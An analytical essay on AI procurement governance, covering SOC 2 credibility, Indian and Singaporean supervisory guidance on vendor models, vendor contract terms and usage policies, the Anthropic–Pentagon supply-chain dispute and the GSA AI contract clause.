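A SOC 2 report may also be unreliable on the matters it does cover. In February 2026, accountants who perform these examinations complained about software companies that promise results in weeks or even hours. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy, Terry O'Brien of Schellman, a compliance firm, said that any five reports from some providers are identical apart from the client's logo. According to the article, a cheap report can satisfy a contract while leaving obvious deficiencies in place. The examiner may also take the client's word on points that need more thorough checks.

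These accountants compete with the cheaper providers, so they have an interest in saying this. But in May 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body behind SOC 2, also alerted the accountants who review other firms' work to the risk of copied engagements. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that where the risk looks high, reviewers may compare about five engagements from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not meet professional standards.

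A new firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, as the vendor Lema AI points out, so a careless firm could issue many reports before anyone examines its work.

The most prominent recent case still consists of allegations. Delve, an AI startup that automates compliance work, was valued at $300 million when an anonymous former client accused it of fraud in March 2026. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company faked evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and told clients they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which treats the accusations as proven, states that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical.

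Delve's founders deny the allegations and blame fabricated claims, selective screenshots and data taken out of context. The startup accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The disputed documents include SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certifications, so the case concerns security more than the behaviour of AI models. If the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

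If the allegations are true, many buyers accepted copied reports without noticing. They were not necessarily careless, because a buyer usually sees only one report from each vendor, and copying is obvious only to someone who has several.

Laws not written for AI can also make companies liable for false assurances. In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia announced consumer protection lawsuits against SpaceX and the companies behind the Grok chatbot. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*).

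These cases concern statements to users rather than certificates, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. But large penalties would increase what a vendor could lose, whatever cap it had agreed with a buyer. Virginia's case rests only on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, so a company worried about similar claims could respond by promising less. Oregon also challenges the product's design, which more cautious wording would not fix.

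### How paperwork might turn into practice

A firm that adopts a policy for show still has to put someone in charge of it. That person may come to care about the job, ask for a budget and learn from people who do the same work elsewhere. Records also let a later auditor or court find out what the firm knew.

Some of the sceptics' own sources allow that formal policies can have real effects. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall, and thought that people who publicly commit to a structure often work harder to make things turn out well. Waldman says that an equal opportunity policy can have substantive effects when a company takes it seriously. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy, introducing an interview with Waldman, accepts much of the critique but calls privacy programmes generally a good thing. The evidence on ISO 14001 is also mixed, since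 the standard reduced one kind of pollution but not another.

Paperwork can also lower the cost of testing. In the invented example, the vendor with a certificate had $12,000 of expected loss left and faced a $40,000 bill for testing. Suppose that, to get the certificate, it had hired an analyst and organised its loan records by the borrower's sex and repayment history. If the test now costs another $10,000, the vendor will run it, because that is less than the expected loss. This works only if the documents contain what the test needs. A vendor that spent its compliance budget on password policies and access logs would have nothing in them to help it find out how its tool treats women.

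A lender could test which account is right by keeping back a set of past loans that the vendor has never seen. It would run the vendor's tool on them before the vendor signed a testing clause or obtained a certificate, and again with each later version. It would need to do the same with similar vendors that had not taken that step, because careful vendors probably seek certificates first and tools may be improving anyway. If the sceptics are right, the vendor's files will grow while the gap in refusal rates stays at about ten percentage points. If paperwork leads to practice, the gap should narrow more than it does at the other vendors, perhaps after a year or two. Researchers have hardly had time to make this comparison for ISO/IEC 42001.

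The lender can get a clue with less effort from the vendor's release history, by asking whether a bad test result has ever delayed a launch or changed a model. If none has, either the product is very good or nobody acts on the tests. Running the tool on the loans the lender kept back would help it tell which.

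## The view that contracts work when a supervisor stands behind the buyer

Some people accept most of the sceptics' criticism of certificates but still think contracts can change conduct if the buyer has to answer to someone. A financial supervisor can examine a bank's models, restrict their use and penalise the bank if it resists. The bank needs the vendor's help to answer an examiner's questions about the vendor's model, so it has a reason to demand that help in the contract. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) now expects every lender it licenses to do something similar to testing a vendor's tool on loans the lender has kept back.

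Supervisors use these powers over technology. In April 2024 RBI barred Kotak Mahindra Bank, a large private lender, from signing up new customers online and from issuing new credit cards. RBI's examiners had found serious weaknesses in the bank's technology, including in how it managed vendors, two years in a row. RBI lifted the ban in February 2025. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) made DBS, the country's largest bank, hold extra capital after repeated outages, and in November 2023 it barred the bank from making non-essential IT changes for six months. Neither case was about AI, but a bank that has watched this happen to a competitor will probably read its vendor contracts more carefully.

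A supervisor can also change the vendor's incentives. In the earlier invented example, the vendor had no reason to pay $40,000 for a bias test once a certificate had reassured its customers. Suppose every lender has to test the tool itself, even if the vendor has a certificate. If the certificate no longer reassures anyone, the vendor's expected loss goes back up to $60,000, and it is better off running the test. It can't avoid that loss by selling to less careful lenders, because the supervisor expects the same of all of them.

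Examiners also see more than any single buyer because they can compare test results from many lenders that use the same tool. If 29 of 30 lenders find that the tool wrongly refuses women twice as often as men, and one finds no difference, the examiner knows to question that lender first.

### The shadow of hierarchy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf wrote of negotiations in the "shadow of hierarchy", where the parties know that the state can impose a decision if they fail to reach an acceptable one. The state may never step in, but the possibility makes the parties more willing to agree. With AI in banking, this pressure falls mostly on the bank, because the supervisor can give orders to the bank but usually not to the vendor.

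Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse argued in *Governance without a state* (2010) that where the state is too weak to make such a threat, voluntary arrangements need some substitute for it. A country with thin AI law isn't necessarily in that position, because it can still have a strong supervisor in one sector. Indian legislation gave RBI the power to inspect banks, issue binding directions and impose fines long before anyone was selling AI credit scores, and RBI can use that power on a bank whose models are badly run.

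A supervisor can write and revise guidance without a legislature, and breaking it is not usually an offence. MAS issues both binding notices and guidelines. A firm that departs from a guideline commits no offence and pays no civil penalty, but MAS may count the departure against the firm when assessing its risk. A rejected borrower generally cannot sue a bank for ignoring guidance.

American bank regulators distinguish guidance from law more sharply than most. Under a rule they adopted in 2021, they do not take enforcement action against a bank for departing from guidance unless there is something more, such as a breach of law or an unsafe practice. Lawyers can use that rule to help a bank resist an examiner or a vendor resist the bank.

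In India, at least one industry body treats guidance much like law. The Reserve Bank of India wrote its draft guidance on models almost entirely with the word "should" and said it was meant to assist firms. In its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), the Data Security Council of India told its members that the draft made explainability a "hard requirement" and "mandated" fairness assessments. On a strict reading, the draft does neither. But if compliance departments read "should" as "must", the guidance will work much like a statute, at least in its effect on what banks ask for.

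The vendor can end up under a firmer obligation than the lender. Suppose RBI says that a lender should have access to a model's documentation, and the lender writes this into its contract with the vendor. If the vendor withholds the documents, it has broken a contract and may owe damages, while the lender has only failed to follow guidance.

### What the Reserve Bank of India expects

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) published its first draft on model risk, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024), in August 2024. It dealt with the models that lenders use to select, score and price borrowers. In June 2026 RBI replaced it with a much broader draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), which covers models of every kind, including a spreadsheet if a lender uses it to set interest rates. The new draft applies to banks, cooperative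 lenders, finance companies of all sizes, and the credit information companies that keep borrowers' records.

RBI took comments until 24 July and issued the final guidance on 3 December. According to EconoTimes, RBI holds lenders accountable for models from outside providers and expects independent validation, risk tiers and human oversight, all of which were in the draft. The report does not cover contract terms or what a lender should do when a vendor withholds information, so the details below on those points come from the June draft.

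A lender is accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, whoever built it, so shifting losses to its vendor gives it only limited protection. Under the American template by Lutz and colleagues, for example, the vendor would have to compensate the lender for biased output, but the lender would still have to explain to RBI why it was refusing creditworthy women.

Before buying a model, the lender should check the provider's credibility, the soundness and limits of its method, and the quality of the data it used, and then rate the model's risk. The rating depends on how much the model matters to the business and to consumers, how complex it is and, for AI, how far the lender relies on it and how much it decides on its own. A model that decides who gets a loan should not get a low rating just because it is simple. A committee of the lender's board has to approve any high-risk model, and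 should watch vendors' models especially closely whatever their rating.

People who did not build the model and do not own or use it should validate it by examining its inputs, design and performance and whether it suits its intended use. They should do this before and after the lender starts using it, whenever someone modifies it, and at regular intervals. The lender has to arrange this even if the vendor supplies a certificate or its own validation report. The findings should reach the board committee or its delegate within three months.

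This is the strongest part of the guidance, because the lender can do much of the work with little help from the vendor. The lender will struggle to judge the model's design without technical documents, but it can run its own past loans through the tool and count the mistakes, as in the earlier test on 2,000 loans.

The lender could miss a bias against women, depending on how it measures fairness. Under RBI's draft, lenders should assess their models for fairness and fix any problems, for example by recalibrating or redesigning the model, but the draft doesn't specify a measure of fairness. A lender could therefore compare only approval rates, as a vendor could under a vague contract term, although an examiner can at least ask the lender why it chose that measure.

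**Contract terms.** The draft lists three kinds of provision that a lender should obtain from the vendor:

- technical documents that explain the model's design, configuration, assumptions and operation well enough for the lender to validate it
- audit rights for the lender and its supervisor, which either may exercise through outside experts
- arrangements for continuity and exit.

The standard for documents is good because it depends on what the lender needs to do with them. A vendor cannot meet it with a glossy description of its "responsible AI" principles. The supervisor's audit right is also important. It lets RBI inspect a company it does not license, though only because the company agreed to this in a contract with a lender.

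Of the eight safety clauses described earlier, the draft names only documentation, audit and exit as contract terms. Its list is open-ended, and a careful lender will need others. RBI expects a documented assessment before any change to a model, so the lender needs advance notice from the vendor. RBI also expects lenders to review incidents and near misses, which is hard if the vendor doesn't report them. Human override needs less help from the vendor, since the lender can always have its own staff reverse a decision or stop using the tool.

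The draft's most serious omission is that it does not require a flow-down clause in the vendor's contract, which would impose duties on the foreign developer of the foundation model behind the vendor's tool. The lender should record the tool's dependence on that model in its inventory of models. It should also consider the risks of relying on a few providers, being unable to validate a model fully, and receiving updates that change the model's behaviour.

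If a provider does not disclose enough about an AI model, RBI expects the lender to identify the resulting risks and reduce them, for instance by using the model less, but does not tell it to stop using the model. This is realistic, because no developer of a leading foundation model is likely to show an Indian finance company everything it might want to see, and a ban could leave small lenders with no tool. But it also gives lenders a way to avoid the expectation that their contracts provide enough documentation for validation. The effect depends largely on how strictly examiners judge whether a lender has reduced the risk.

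Suppose the vendor in the example will not explain how its tool weighs irregular deposits. The lender accepts the tool's approvals but sends every refusal to a loan officer. The tool refuses 600 of the 2,000 applicants, and the officers approve half of the creditworthy people among them. The share of creditworthy women refused falls from 20% to 10%, and the share of creditworthy men from 10% to 5%. Creditworthy women are still twice as likely as creditworthy men to be refused, but 85 more of them get loans.

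At $2 a case, the reviews cost the lender $1,200. The lender can cite that cost when the contract comes up for renewal, and the vendor can decide whether keeping its secret is worth a discount. A restriction on use that costs the lender nothing, such as a warning in the staff manual, would give neither of them a reason to change.

### Singapore's two stages

MAS has given firms longer to prepare. It consulted on its draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 and issued the final guidelines on 7 October. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reported that firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first stage covers oversight and systems for managing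 risk, and the second covers controls over the life cycle of an AI system and the skills and capacity a firm needs to run it.

The expectations most likely to affect vendor contracts probably belong to the second stage. When MAS announced the draft, in a release carried on Mondo Visione, it listed third-party risks under life cycle controls, along with fairness, human oversight, testing and change management. If the final guidelines keep that arrangement, a bank has until October 2028 to meet them in full. A three-year contract signed in December 2026 would still have more than a year to run then, so a bank that wants to avoid reopening it should ask for the terms now.

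Some of the pressure already exists. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* notes that in its draft, MAS also applied its existing expectations and requirements on outsourcing and third-party services to third-party AI. A bank that buys an AI service can therefore have duties to MAS over that contract before either stage begins. The gap until 2028 is mainly in matters specific to AI, such as testing a model for fairness or noticing drift in its behaviour.

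The Singaporean text seems less specific about contracts than the Indian one. The "contractual protections" that Bird & Bird found in the draft could mean almost anything. A large bank may prefer this because it can negotiate the terms each tool requires, but a small bank has less to show a vendor that asks where MAS requires an audit clause.

This looseness is deliberate, because MAS wants firms to apply the guidelines in proportion to their risks. Tan reports that respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for that approach. They included ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, which backed the guidelines' aims while sending MAS detailed comments. Proportionality makes sense when the same text covers a bank that lets AI decide on loans and a fund manager that uses it to tidy up emails. But it also lets a firm decide that its use of AI is low-risk and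 needs little from the vendor, unless MAS disagrees.

Firms that want more detail can use a handbook with case studies, which MAS developed with a consortium of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, and published in March 2026. It should help smaller firms, which can copy a method that a larger one has already paid to develop. But Edelman's work on employment law suggests that when supervised firms help define good compliance, they may settle on whatever they already do. MAS can correct for that more easily than an American judge could, because its examiners see how a practice works inside many firms.

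MAS may also add to the guidelines before they fully apply. It plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. A bank that signs a contract for an AI agent today may therefore have to amend it twice.

### How binding the texts are

The Indian and Singaporean guidance builds on older outsourcing rules, some of which bind firms more tightly. RBI issued binding directions on outsourced IT services in 2023, and such directions prevail over its draft model guidance if the two conflict. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) imposes similar requirements on technology contracts by statute. It covers AI services that a European bank buys from a technology supplier, including one in a country without AI law, although it does not deal specifically with AI.

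| Text | What it asks of contracts | Legal force | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBI's guidance on models | In the June draft: documents sufficient for validation, audit rights for lender and supervisor, continuity and exit | Guidance; binding RBI directions prevail in a conflict | Issued 3 December 2026 |
| RBI's directions on IT outsourcing | Audit and access rights for lender and RBI, responsibility for subcontractors, exit | Binding on licensed firms | October 2023 |
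| MAS's guidelines on AI risk | In the draft: contractual protections, with the details left largely to the firm | Guidelines; MAS may weigh a departure in its risk assessment | October 2027 for oversight; October 2028 for life cycle controls |
| The EU's DORA | For important functions: access, inspection and audit rights, incident help, exit, conditions on subcontracting | Law | January 2025 |

The Financial Stability Board, through which the authorities of the largest economies coordinate, published a set of practices on AI in October 2026. It does not license or examine banks, so its practices can reach a contract only if a national supervisor adopts them. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, which issued a guidance note on AI in February 2026, licenses the firms it addresses. This probably matters more to a vendor than how the two documents are worded, because only a licensing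 authority can make a customer stop using the vendor's product.

### Where the supervisor's reach ends

RBI's list of covered firms is long but includes only financial firms. Its supervision partly reaches unlicensed loan apps, because they often lend through a licensed finance company, which is then responsible for the models it relies on. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool or an employer that buys software to sort job applications has no equivalent of an RBI examiner, so buyers outside finance need some other reason to use their audit clauses.

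Even inside finance, protecting the bank and protecting its customers are different aims. When it released its draft, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) explained that weak control of models could expose licensed firms to "financial, operational, compliance, and reputational risks". Those are all risks to the lender, like the ones Waldman heard about in privacy programmes. The draft itself also says that lenders should not use models that harm consumers, and that their complaints procedures should cover customer-facing models. But a woman who sees only a refusal is unlikely to complain of bias. Wrongly refusing a borrower also does not threaten a bank's solvency, and an examiner who has a week may look first at the loans the bank did make.

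Examination can itself become a paperwork exercise. RBI's draft calls for an inventory of models, a log of every change, written reasons for approvals, and records of retired models kept for at least ten years. An examiner could spend the whole visit checking that these exist and never ask anyone to run the tool. Meyer and Rowan's account of accreditation would predict this. An examiner would learn more in less time by picking one model and asking the lender to repeat its fairness test on the spot, but only if the supervisor employs people who can tell a good test from a bad one.

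Small lenders face a related problem. RBI wants each firm's controls to match its size and the risk of its models, yet every lender must validate each vendor model it uses. Suppose 200 small lenders use the same credit tool and a proper validation costs each of them $20,000. Together they would spend $4 million examining one product. They are more likely to hire the same few consultants, who will be tempted to sell each lender nearly the same report, as some SOC 2 providers allegedly do. A shared validation would be cheaper and probably better, as long as each lender also tested the tool on its own borrowers.

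Timing is a weaker objection than it looks for Singapore, since banks can ask for the terms before they need them. It is harder to judge for India, where the June draft had no start date or transition period and DSCI expected comments on the timetable, among other points. EconoTimes adds that RBI may issue further AI-specific requirements, also with no date given. A vendor that dislikes a clause can reasonably argue for waiting until the rules are settled.

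The hardest problem is that the supervisor's power extends only to the bank. If a vendor refuses an audit, RBI can criticise or fine the lender or restrict its use of the tool, but it cannot use this guidance to order the vendor to open its files. Some other authorities supervise suppliers directly. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks as though the banks performed them. Under DORA, European authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical, inspect it and penalise it for failing to cooperate. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and India's own Tata Consultancy Services.

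Direct supervision also has limits. If a critical supplier rejects a recommendation from the European authorities, the authorities' last resort is to have banks suspend their use of the service. That threat is credible when European banks provide a good part of the supplier's revenue. RBI can make the same threat without a law like DORA, by restricting the lenders it supervises one at a time, but a developer that earns very little from Indian finance companies could choose to give up their business.

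## The view that the stronger party decides which norms spread

On a fourth view, the party with more bargaining power decides what a contract requires. Its terms may require more safety than the other party would have chosen, or less, or may have nothing to do with safety. For example, a developer that can do without its Indian customers can ignore their terms and make them accept its own. People who hold the hopeful view, or the view that relies on supervisors, assume instead that the buyer wants safety and the vendor needs pushing.

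### What vendors write into their own contracts

Few buyers get to negotiate with the company that built the model. Writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about two years after ChatGPT's launch, Goodwin lawyers Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene said that developers offered off-the-shelf agreements to individuals and small businesses, and enterprise versions to larger businesses. Developers negotiated only with their very largest customers, who typically paid more for better protection.

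Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compared AI vendors' terms with those of ordinary online software. CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and computing, published the analysis, which used data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* later repeated several of the figures and added the market average for intellectual property claims.

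| Share of contracts in which the vendor | AI vendors | Ordinary software or market average |
|---|---|---|
| Caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Protects the customer against others' intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% |
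| Claims more rights over customer data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

AI vendors cap their liability only slightly more often than other software companies do. The larger gaps are in how much less often they promise that their products will work as documented and comply with the law. Good documentation for a credit tool is of little use to a lender if the vendor never promised that the tool would behave as documented. The missing promise to comply with the law matters less to buyers where AI law is thin.

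Mack describes the data as "a sampling of contracts" and gives no number or date. All the AI percentages would fit a sample of just 24, where one contract would move each figure by about four points. The real sample may be much larger, but a gap as small as the one on liability caps is weak evidence. TermScout also has a commercial interest in buyers worrying about vendors' terms. Its *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company does not yet score clauses on matters such as model transparency and algorithmic accountability because the market has not settled on what is normal.

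Negotiation may not help much either. In Legal Evolution's *What Is Market for Limitation of Vendor Liability* (2022), the vendor's liability was limited in about 97% of the forms vendors proposed, 47% of the forms customers proposed, and almost 93% of the contracts they negotiated. The negotiated contracts were therefore much closer to the vendors' position, though the results on how high to set the cap were more mixed. These figures are not specific to AI, but AI vendors with few competitors should do at least as well. A low cap also weakens the vendor's reason to test, as in the earlier example of the $100,000 limit on damages.

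### Safety as a condition of sale

A vendor that can refuse its customers' safety clauses can also impose safety duties on them. Suppose the foreign developer's usage policy lets lenders use its model only if a person reviews every refusal. The vendor in Bengaluru has to accept this to get the model, and it passes the duty on to the Indian lender. Reviewing 600 refusals costs the lender $1,200, as before, though neither RBI nor a client in Frankfurt asked for the review. The developer could impose the same duty on lenders in Lagos and Lima that day, without waiting for legislation in either country.

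Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's had 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. All 30 policies prohibited content that breaks the law, 21 explicitly prohibited discrimination, and eight restricted medical advice. Five developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, restricted legal and financial advice.

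Of the 30 developers, 22 also protected their own commercial interests. Six prohibited customers from training other models on their model's output, and another 16 prohibited them from using the model to build a competing service. By comparison, 21 explicitly prohibited content that harms children, although the ban on illegal content would cover much of that. Two Chinese developers, Baidu and DeepSeek, prohibited content "subverting state power", in line with Chinese rules on generative AI. A company in Nairobi that accepted those terms would have agreed to Chinese political limits regardless of what Kenyan law allowed.

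Developers can change these policies to suit a different kind of customer. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Klyman also points out that a client's cautious lawyers may recommend a model with no such restrictions, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep their lists of prohibited uses short.

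A developer can enforce a policy by limiting how many requests a customer makes or by closing its account. The vendor in Bengaluru would have no product without the model, so that threat is much stronger than any an Indian lender can make to the developer. But the developer has to notice the breach first, and developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, according to Klyman. Automatic screening can flag a request to write a fraudulent email, but it can't determine from bank statements whether a loan officer will later review the refusal.

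The developer sees even less when someone else runs the model. Cloud companies that resell several developers' models have their own usage policies, and Klyman found little evidence that they also enforced the developers' policies. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a customer can run the model on its own computers, where the developer has few ways to monitor how it is used. Klyman still expected companies to comply more than individuals, because companies have lawyers who worry about breaking contracts. That seems plausible for a bank, but less so for a small loan app.

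Usage policies also shift blame from the vendor to the customer. Charkoudian and Tene note that customers may have to compensate a vendor for claims that arise when they violate its policies, and that vendors may warn them against relying on the output for consequential decisions. A lender that uses a model's summary to refuse a loan is doing roughly what the vendor warned against. The vendor still gets paid for the summary, and it has a written record that it advised against this use.

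### When the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions

A restriction of this kind lasts only as long as the vendor is willing to lose customers over it. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested this with Anthropic. The department had been using Anthropic's Claude model in military operations since 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

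In January 2026 the department asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company wanted assurances on both, and that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

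On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that buying AI from Anthropic was a risk to the military supply chain. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

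The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in it or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they were fighting over who decides which uses are allowed. An army that has built a model into its planning can't easily wait for a software company to decide whether an operation fits the company's policy. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

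Anthropic argued in court that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing, and that the same could happen to any contractor whose views the government dislikes. Other vendors also saw a threat to themselves, and Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic. Another argument is that "any lawful use" is a reassuring limit only if the law already prohibits the worst uses. Where it doesn't, the vendor's restriction may be the only one.

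The courts have split, partly because Anthropic challenged two parallel designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. On 27 August she set aside the designation before her, calling the government's record "slim". Lin found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

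In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

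On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

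Anthropic kept its restrictions under pressure from the Pentagon and lost it as a customer, so a very powerful buyer could choose its supplier but could not rewrite that supplier's policy. Still, the consequences for Anthropic were far worse than a lost sale. A bank that dislikes a usage policy can only take its business elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also threaten the vendor's sales to other companies, and every other AI developer has now seen it do so. Some of them will probably think harder before refusing a similar request, though confirming this would take evidence about their own contracts.

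The government also did not act as a single buyer throughout. In September, between the two courts' rulings, Anthropic extended its offer of Claude to federal agencies at $1 per user until the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

### A standard clause for federal buyers

That offer ran through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the federal government. In March 2026, days after the designation, GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft made the Pentagon's demand a contract term for every AI vendor.

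GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. It targeted filters, use restrictions and other controls around the model, and would not have required vendors to retrain the model itself. In *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), Gibson Dunn also expected the draft to affect guardrails that go beyond what the law requires.

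The same draft asked for a good deal of safety. Vendors had to:

- make human oversight possible
- report security incidents within 72 hours
- supply documents on testing and known biases when asked
- make a reasonable effort to let the government try a major new version for 30 days before withdrawing the old one
- give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the guardrails.

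GSA could also run its own tests on the system at any time. It wanted to be told if a vendor loosened its guardrails, but it also forbade the vendor to apply some of them to the government. Baker Botts noted that models often refuse a question because they can't answer it reliably, so removing those refusals could make the output less truthful, even though the draft also required truthful output.

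The draft also differed from the Indian lender on what counts as bias. It told vendors not to manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. A vendor with customers in both countries could be required under one contract to check how its tool treats women, and be wary of doing so because of the other.

Vendors objected strongly. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thought GSA had identified a real problem but called the draft "governance by sledgehammer" (quoted in Compliance Week). In June GSA published a revised version (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It limited the government's licence to the scope of each contract and to the features the vendor sells commercially. That would probably leave ordinary guardrails in place, since they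 are part of the commercial product. GSA also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models and exempted trade secrets from disclosure. Will reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a "class deviation", which works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) sets out the main terms. The government may test a model for bias and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The final clause keeps the seven-day notice requirement for weaker guardrails. Among subcontractors, the duties now apply only to those that handle government data, as Nvidia had argued they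 should. The clause also takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so it overrides a conflicting usage policy.

Most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" has gone, and Tillipman responded "Hallelujah". Vendors must instead make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reported that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, considered this much better but thought it left an official some room to coerce a vendor.

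Neither side got everything it wanted. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and GSA refused. But GSA had first demanded an almost unlimited licence and settled for less after two rounds of comments. Its spokesperson said the revised clause reflected that engagement. If the American government has to bargain like this, a lender in Pune is unlikely to get much from a supplier just by demanding it.

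### Whether buyers can pool their power

The lender could write that email with other buyers. Buyers can agree on the same clauses or send one team of auditors on behalf of them all. If pooling works, small buyers could create bargaining power and together become the stronger party.

Shared clauses are easy to find and save buyers a lawyer's fee, but they give vendors no new reason to agree. Besides the EU's model clauses and the GovAI Coalition's templates, the American venture capital association has a form with standard promises about generative AI for companies that sell shares. Charkoudian and Tene call it commonly used, but it governs investments rather than purchases of AI, and an investor deciding whether to fund a startup is already in a strong position. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) offers buyer-friendly wording on human oversight and other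 topics, then advises buyers who can't negotiate to consider how much risk they can tolerate.

GSA's clause is a better example of pooling, because one text covers the combined purchases of many agencies. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, suggests that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice, early access to the new model and buyer-run tests, but doesn't assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. The clause shows that pooled demand can get safety terms into a contract, but it has been in force for less than two months, so there isn't yet evidence that vendors behave differently.

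Private buyers would also have to stay united. Suppose an audit clause would cost a vendor $300,000 a year, and 20 lenders each pay the vendor $20,000 a year. If one lender threatens to leave, only $20,000 is at risk, so the vendor ignores the threat. If all 20 threaten to leave together, $400,000 is at risk and the vendor should give in (ignoring what it would save by no longer serving them). But it could offer $2,000 off to any lender that signs without the clause. Once six accept, at a cost of $12,000, the other 14 pay only $280,000 in total, which is less than the clause would cost, so the vendor can refuse them. Lenders would find that discount much harder to accept if their supervisor expected every lender to have the clause.

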